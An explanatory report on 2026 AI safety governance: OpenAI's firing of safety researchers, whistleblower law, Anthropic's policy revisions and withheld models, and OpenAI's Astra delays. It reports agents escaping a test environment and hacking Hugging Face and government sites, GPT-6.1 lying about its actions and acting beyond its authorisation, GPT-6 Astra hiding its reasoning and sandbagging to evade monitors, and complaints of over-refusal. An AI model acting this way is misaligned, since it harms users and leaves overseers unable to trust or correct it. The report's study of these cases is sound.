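Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It told The Wall Street Journal that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, allegedly by sharing some with an outside safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least part of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure.

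Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that "talking to METR" was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

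Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI set out their case in a public letter on 8 October. They addressed it to OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work and speak as they had before. OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that its decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

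OpenAI's reply may be accurate about its motive without answering the researchers' main worry. A company has to protect the design of its systems, especially after its agents have broken into other people's. But staff who work with outside testers need to know what they may share, and OpenAI has not said publicly what these three shared that it did not allow. If their colleagues can't tell either, the careful ones will share less with METR than the company would allow. OpenAI had given METR and another group, Redwood Research, six days inside the company to examine the Hugging Face attack, and they could have learned much less if their contact had been cautious.

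The researchers wrote to the SSC only after losing their jobs. The SSC can halt a release, but it is unclear whether it can review a dismissal.

### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts. In California, for example, an employer may not punish an employee for telling the authorities, or someone at the company who can investigate, about conduct the employee reasonably believes is illegal. This works well for fraud or illegal waste dumping, but it did little for OpenAI's testers in May 2024, because no law set a minimum testing period for chatbots. The "right to warn" signatories likewise wrote that many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated".

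Protecting employees over every disagreement about risk would cause problems. Reviewers often disagree in good faith, and managers have to be able to choose between their views. If any recorded objection made an employee hard to dismiss, poor performers would have a reason to file objections to protect their jobs.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the act. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping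 with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for internal reports, give each person who uses it a monthly update, and brief their officers and directors on the reports at least every quarter. They must not brief any officer or director on a report that accuses that person. A rule like this would have given OpenAI's directors in 2023 a source of information other than Altman.

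The European Union's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. A badly inadequate safety review can breach the act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The directive also protects some people who go to the press.

| Who the employee tells | Protected by SB 53? | Protected by the EU directive? |
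|---|---|---|
| A manager or internal investigator | Yes | Yes |
| A public authority | Yes, the state attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, a responsible authority such as the AI Office |
| An outside safety group, in private | No | Generally no |
| The press | No | Only if earlier reports brought no adequate action, or in cases such as imminent danger |

The directive may do little for a safety researcher in San Francisco, because it was written for people working under European employment law. Nolan reported that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, knew of no law protecting employees who disclose information to outside safety organisations, as was alleged at OpenAI. Bullock thought such disclosures probably shouldn't be protected, but he withheld judgement on the dismissals themselves. An outside group can leak secrets, and no public body supervises what it does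 with them. But groups such as METR often understand the models better than the authorities designated by law to receive employees' reports.

SB 53 would also not protect many of the people who objected to the products described so far. The reviewers who wanted to block Bard, the testers uneasy about the flattering GPT-4o and the Meta staff who asked for parental controls were not warning of a catastrophe as the act defines one. Beiermeister's objection to adult mode would not qualify either. A tester who believed that OpenAI had skipped a dangerous-capability test promised in its published framework would have a much stronger claim to protection.

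The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would cover more people. It would protect employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not take these rights away. Neither chamber of Congress is known to have passed the bill as of early December 2026.

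Even a strong law usually helps employees only after they have lost their jobs. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's blog post, covers an engineer's allegation that xAI retaliated against warnings about its chatbot. The firm explains that someone dismissed before their equity vests may be able to claim its value as damages. That could matter a great deal to the engineer, but a court is unlikely to decide such a case until long after the product goes on sale.

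### How far to trust people who left

Much of the public evidence about these companies comes from former employees, who are not a representative sample. People who think a safety review went well have little reason to resign over it or call a journalist. Some critics leave for a competitor, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic within weeks of criticising OpenAI, so his account of OpenAI's priorities also helped his next employer. Others are suing, or already held strong views about AI risk when they joined. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. William Saunders, for example, left OpenAI before the GPT-4o launch.

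Former employees who criticize a company sometimes stand to lose money by doing so. In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot if Musk won. Markov had moved to Anthropic by then, so he had interests on both sides. Kokotajlo had been willing to give up $1.7 million to remain free to speak, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though a sincere critic can still be wrong about a model.

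Current employees and managers have biases too. They may own shares, want a promotion or be defending a decision they made. An account from either group is more credible when the person saw the events directly and documents support it, or when the company concedes the main facts. Piper's report on the exit agreements met all of these tests, since she had the documents and OpenAI changed its policy. Other people who knew the team have supported Leike's complaint about computing power. The public has two conflicting statements about Beiermeister's dismissal and no documents.

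## Anthropic's changing commitments and withheld models

Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training new models, or delay releasing them, if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that a company that paused alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. Two months later, it withheld its strongest model from the public, although its new policy did not clearly require this.

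### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, three months before OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's policy covered catastrophes that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

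Each level required its own safeguards. Anthropic had to make an ASL-3 model's weights hard to steal before training it. Before releasing the model, it had to have world-class experts attack the safeguards and fail to get seriously dangerous help. Anthropic expected the testing to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each subject. OpenAI's framework gives no comparable estimate.

Anthropic also set a schedule for spotting danger early. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, and at least every three months. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough that a model which triggered them would still need six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly missed the trigger at one test could grow at most fourfold before the next, which left a margin of

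6 ÷ 4 = 1.5.

If a model triggered the tests before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training. It could resume only after putting the safeguards in place or showing that the test had been overcautious. It promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause" and allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. It also wrote that just because other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

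Anthropic had difficulty following this schedule. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and that the tests in one subject had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the added risk minimal, dropped the fixed margin and extended the interval between tests to six months. It explained that the three-month deadline had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly, so a deadline set for safety had rushed testers as a launch date can.

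Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. That same month, it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of outside users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. That may be correct, but the change also shows how easily a company can adjust its own standard just as it becomes burdensome to meet.

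### Who can approve a release or change the policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on releases. They base their decision on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and why it thinks continuing is justified. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree.

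The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders meant to keep Anthropic faithful to its public purpose. Its main power is over the board, and its role in individual decisions varies.

| Decision | Who decides | The Trust's role |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Learns of the decision afterwards |
| Decision to proceed that relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous | The same two, plus the board | Must approve |
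| Change to the policy | Board | Gives advice |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Anthropic | Can demand one and must approve the reviewers |
| Election of directors | Shareholders and the Trust | Elects four of seven |

The Trust gained its powers over outside reviews in April 2026. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the Trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. Under the policy, it can do so only when Anthropic relies heavily on the comparison with rivals. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether that comparison is important enough to require the Trust's approval.

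The Trust elects four of the seven directors, which should still give it considerable influence, since a board can dismiss a chief executive. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of those four seats was vacant in early October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The Trust's directors therefore no longer had a majority, and Dario Amodei breaks any tie. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public.

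Anthropic's planned share offering will change the balance again. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company is creating five classes of common stock and selling only one to the public. A single special share would give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Trust would keep electing most of the board (Popular AI, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), quoted earlier as thezvi, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He thinks the Trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

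The founders have less control than Musk has at SpaceX, because they can't choose most of the directors by themselves and would have to agree with one another. Even so, a trustee would have few ways to stop a release over the founders' objections.

### The revision of February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. It argued that the danger to the public depends on what all AI developers do. If one company paused development to build safeguards while the others continued, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

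Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the results were often too ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. Laboratory studies that might have shown a high risk took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic also wrote, quoting the research organisation RAND, that some of the security it might need against the best-equipped governments was "currently not possible". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

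The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but stronger ones are now mostly recommendations. It still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have good safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise covers a close race against careless companies, where commercial pressure would be greatest. A revision in April added that Anthropic remained free to pause in other circumstances, but did not commit it to doing so.

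In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, objected that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argued that a real pause could also have shown governments that the danger was serious, and doubted that a Risk Report admitting high risk would have the same effect. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

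Williams and Freund were less troubled than many critics because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. The promise to pause had also been weaker than it looked since October 2024, when a footnote began allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund concluded that it was better to be honest about these limits than to leave in place a promise the company would break. They welcomed the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

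Other critics were harsher. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped trusting safety promises from any AI company. Their complaint is strong because people relied on the promise. Employees may have joined Anthropic because of it, and other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's.

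The rewrite also replaced a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy set a much higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the old threshold to require it, which counts against the idea that it was trying to avoid the work. But it no longer had to make such a case for future models that crossed the old threshold.

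Anthropic's case for the revision depends on Anthropic being more careful than the company that would overtake it. Every developer can believe that about itself, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic's claim became harder to defend in August 2026. OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns days after Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic told Axios that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed.

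### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general use because it was much better at hacking computer systems than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools.

The danger was real, though perhaps narrower than the announcement suggested. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. The evidence that the model was much better at finding flaws was less clear.

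The decision seems to have been a matter of judgement, since the policy contained no threshold for hacking. Williams and Freund noted that the February rewrite had removed all references to cyber operations, and that the old policy had only kept the subject under assessment. The 2023 policy did, however, describe giving a dangerous model to a small group of vetted users. Anthropic's executives chose not to release Mythos Preview widely, although doing so would not have broken a clear rule. There is no public sign that a safety reviewer demanded the restriction or that an executive resisted it.

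On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as the restricted one, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had given defenders a head start of roughly two months. A staged release is meant to provide this time, although large organisations can take longer than that to repair their software.

Anthropic could plainly afford to withhold its best model in the second quarter, and its revenue shows no clear loss from doing so. Fortune (2026) reported preliminary revenue of more than $11.5 billion for that quarter, more than double the first quarter's $4.73 billion. Revenue might have grown even faster with a full release.

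The safeguards on the public version seem to have hurt Anthropic's business more. Customers complained that Fable refused too many legitimate requests and that Anthropic required their data to be stored so it could monitor for misuse. Mowshowitz lists the data rules among the reasons for slower growth that summer, along with disappointing models and strong competition.

Anthropic responded with updated filters that intervened 85% less often on medical and biological questions and, for some users, about 60% less often on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. The company also introduced a way to monitor businesses' use without storing their data. Anthropic may have made the filters more accurate rather than accepted more risk. The figures Axios reported don't include how many harmful requests the new filters let through, so they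 can't show which happened.

### Model 2

Anthropic disclosed another unreleased model, "Model 2", in the Risk Report it published on 14 August 2026. The report described a "noticeable improvement" over Mythos 5 on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic said it had no current plans to release the model publicly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

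Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of them. By that account, Anthropic never planned a launch, so nobody blocked one. The company could also have had commercial reasons not to release the model, such as the cost of running it or a better successor in development. Without further evidence, Model 2 shouldn't be grouped with Mythos Preview as a release given up for safety.

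Anthropic could still use the withheld model internally. Its staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, generating data and multi-step tasks that the models carry out. A model that helps the company build later models can be very valuable even if it has no outside customers.

Anthropic probably disclosed Model 2 because its policy requires it to report publicly on an internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than the models already covered. Few outsiders would otherwise have known that Model 2 existed. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop using such a model.

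In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Its models had gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to show further improvement.

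### METR's review

On 20 October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was true as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well.

In August, Anthropic had instead emphasised its safeguards, telling Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. If good safeguards keep the risk low, a stronger model with the same safeguards may also be fairly safe. But if the risk is low because the models' abilities are weak, each improvement removes some of the protection.

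METR called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold them, but readers of the public version would have formed too favourable an impression. Anthropic itself admitted that its tests no longer captured improvements in Model 2, which supports part of METR's criticism.

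The review came more than two months after the report, and METR could not have blocked anything. The policy asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days but allows Anthropic to go ahead before they finish. Employees who see the full report can also object if the public version is misleading. In July, however, Anthropic went from guaranteeing the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance to guaranteeing it to at least 200 people. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material, and continued to give the rest of those staff a lightly redacted version.

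In an amended prospectus of 10 November, Anthropic said it had reached its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, based on what it expected from future models. It must now get an outside review whenever a Risk Report on such models leaves out important information. Reaching the threshold requires Anthropic to delay only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are all demonstrably careful. Either condition would be hard to establish while several companies are releasing strong models in quick succession.

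### The share offering

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public throughout these months. It submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus in June and filed a public version, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, on 26 October. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the offering to put increasing pressure on the company's unusual governance. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicted that demands for profit would test Anthropic's commitment to the public good.

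A filing of 2 November showed why investors might be impatient. Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year. The payments are due over time and revenue is still growing quickly, so the company is not necessarily overstretched. But it needs revenue to keep growing, and long delays to new models would put that growth at risk. In 2023, Anthropic promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause, but the 2026 policy's list of governance commitments includes no such promise.

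Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. With that much money, it could survive a delay of several months, so the fear of falling behind is probably a stronger pressure than the need for money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus describes using AI to build better AI as central to the business and warns that the company could lose to its rivals without it. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

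None of this proves that the offering changed a particular safety decision. Four months before it submitted the draft, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, and only two months before, it restricted Mythos Preview. The easing of Fable's safeguards came closest in time to the offering, but customer complaints could also explain it.

### Objections from inside and outside

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly in September 2026. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the dangers better than OpenAI's but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Anthropic had used the same reasoning in February to justify dropping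 the pause.

Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for controlling AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

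Marks's remark describes the mood at AI companies and is not a survey, but it gives some reason to doubt that reviewers see dangers which executives don't understand. Some of the employees who spoke to Axios in November thought their own leaders didn't understand the dangers. If Marks is right, better information from reviewers may not change many decisions, because the executives are already worried and have decided to continue.

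Hubinger and Marks were able to write this publicly, which is modest evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism. Its policy forbids agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, and lets employees report suspected breaches anonymously. However, Hubinger and Marks didn't name a release that Anthropic should have stopped, and neither did Coxon in the remarks Nolan quotes, so this doesn't show how the company treats someone who tries to block a launch.

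Nolan also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Axios had written in August that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. Both reports can be true if Anthropic paused only some of its training. Executives at the two companies have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because stronger models usually follow their users' intentions better.

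On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the decision to drop the pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories want AI development to go faster and others want it to stop, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should have done instead.

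Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus makes it hard for the company to deny that it is racing. Anthropic already argues that a race without it would be more dangerous, and that only rules binding every developer can slow the race. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but they pointed out in March that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for such rules. They also suggested that Anthropic could, on its own, require board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability. The version of the policy that took effect in July still leaves ordinary releases to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

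## OpenAI's Astra models in 2026: releases delayed and cancelled

OpenAI slowed the release of its most capable model in August 2026 and cancelled that model's successor in September, shortly before the planned launch. It cited safety both times. These decisions are stronger evidence than any of the earlier cases that a review can stop a launch, partly because OpenAI said publicly what its tests had found.

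Both models belong to the Astra family. In July, before OpenAI had released any Astra models, some of its experimental agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The incident gave OpenAI much stronger legal, political and commercial reasons to be careful.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Slowed Astra's development over its hacking ability |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest run on hold |
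| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Ended the second pause |
| By 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

### The slowdown and the first pause

On Friday 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that the company would expand its testing, slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference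 that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra was Critical, the level at which it requires safeguards even during development. Applying that rule to a model that only might be Critical means that whoever wants to continue must show that it isn't. This is sensible because testers tend to find more capabilities the longer they look.

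Outsiders can't tell how long Astra was delayed, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company said from the start that it would eventually release the model. OpenAI's reviewers were working out when the company could release Astra and with what protections, and there is no public sign that anyone proposed abandoning it.

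The pause OpenAI announced on 18 August went further because it affected models that did not exist yet. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. OpenAI attributed the changes to the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

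OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes how the company used the pause in training. Engineers isolated the training systems more strictly, expanded monitoring and raised the standards for alignment, meaning how well a model follows its developers' intentions. OpenAI then resumed smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It restarted the largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some experimental runs four days later. Even a two-week gap in training can delay every later model, whereas a late launch delays only one product.

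Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign, Axios reported. She argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than wait a fixed period. Anthropic had decided days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

### The Critical rating and the release of GPT-6 Astra

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

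OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. The testers suspected it might have seen some of the answers during training, so they built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Outside the benchmarks, experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

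The evaluators tested carefully, doubting a perfect score and checking it with fresh material. The result went against OpenAI's commercial interest, because a Critical rating brings heavier obligations. But OpenAI then had to judge whether its own safeguards were good enough, and it had more reason to be generous on that question.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that used tricks to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 requests got past Astra's own refusals, and OpenAI relied on separate monitoring systems to catch those. In another test, the company gave each model extremely difficult hacking tasks and left decoys that would let it cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use the decoys in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

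On 1 September, OpenAI announced the Critical rating and its conclusion that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In the same post, it wrote that it was running a new wave of red-teaming against those safeguards. It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that it had performed the new rounds of automated attacks by then.

Companies often keep testing after they have enough evidence to decide, and these rounds followed weeks of earlier work. Still, OpenAI announced its conclusion before the last wave of tests ended, so a bad result would have forced it to reverse itself within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google also announced updates to their leading models the week of the launch. Nobody has reported that OpenAI set the launch date first and fitted the tests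 to it, as it did with GPT-4o.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but gave the model's most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers, with a programme for security defenders to follow. It ran new monitoring on every public use in which the model operated software tools, and said this took significant computing power. It warned customers that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

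OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, an important step backwards. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. GPT-6 Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected.

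In those tests, people asked the model to hide. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor. But the better Astra is at hiding, the less its good behaviour under observation proves, including in the decoy test. OpenAI knew about this problem when it released the model.

### The second pause and the end of GPT-6.1 Astra

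On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Beaumont (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had also disclosed that some agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. The pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI had said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

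OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the cancellation, on 28 September. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways.

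GPT-6.1 had two problems. The first was deception, as the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had and had not taken. The second concerned what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would go ahead without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Overstepping and misreporting make each other worse. If an agent oversteps but reports it accurately, the user can often repair the damage. If it also gives a false account of what it did, the user may not find out until much later. Both faults matter more in a model that people leave to work alone for hours, and the ability to work that way was GPT-6.1's main improvement. Jain said the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

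Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1. Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont described the decision as a delay, but Zeff reported that the company would turn to making future models safer, so "cancellation" is the better word for GPT-6.1.

### What the bar was and who applied it

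Jain described only one part of the standard in detail, the comparison with GPT-6 Astra. Testers can easily make this comparison by running both models through the same tasks. But if each new model only has to match the last one, a company that starts with a poor model can keep releasing poor models. OpenAI also does not treat every decline as a reason to stop a release, since it had released GPT-6 Astra three and a half weeks earlier knowing that its reasoning was harder to monitor. It is unclear which declines block a launch.

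The Preparedness Framework does not settle this, because lying to a customer about a deleted file is not in itself a severe harm under its definition. OpenAI does count unauthorised actions by a model with Critical hacking skills as a route to severe harm, so the framework may have covered GPT-6.1's faults. In May 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter users, the company also promised to block launches over deception and unreliability. The cancellation fits that promise, though OpenAI is not reported to have invoked it.

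The contrast with that update is encouraging. GPT-6.1 was better at work that customers pay for, but its poor alignment results outweighed that advantage. This may be because the testers had measurements this time, not only an impression.

Researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the outcome, but neither she nor the Associated Press identified who made the final decision. Under OpenAI's published procedure, Altman or someone he chose would normally make it, and no report says that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) ordered a halt. Management most likely accepted its own staff's advice.

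If so, nobody used a veto. Customers would not have received GPT-6.1 either way, but advice works only while executives are inclined to take it. A different chief executive, or Altman in a worse financial quarter, could hear the same results and release the model anyway.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks. By 17 November, the research group Epoch AI had reported that it roughly tied with Anthropic's best public model on an index of many benchmarks. OpenAI's September statements don't explain how GPT-6.2 passed OpenAI's tests, because Jain's statement to the press gave no score that a successor would have to reach. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of GPT-6.2 with the two earlier Astra models on the same tests for deception and scope authorisation. If GPT-6.2 did at least as well as GPT-6, OpenAI probably repaired the faults. If the company changed the tests or the pass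 mark in between, the cancellation would mean much less.

### The Safety and Security Committee's record

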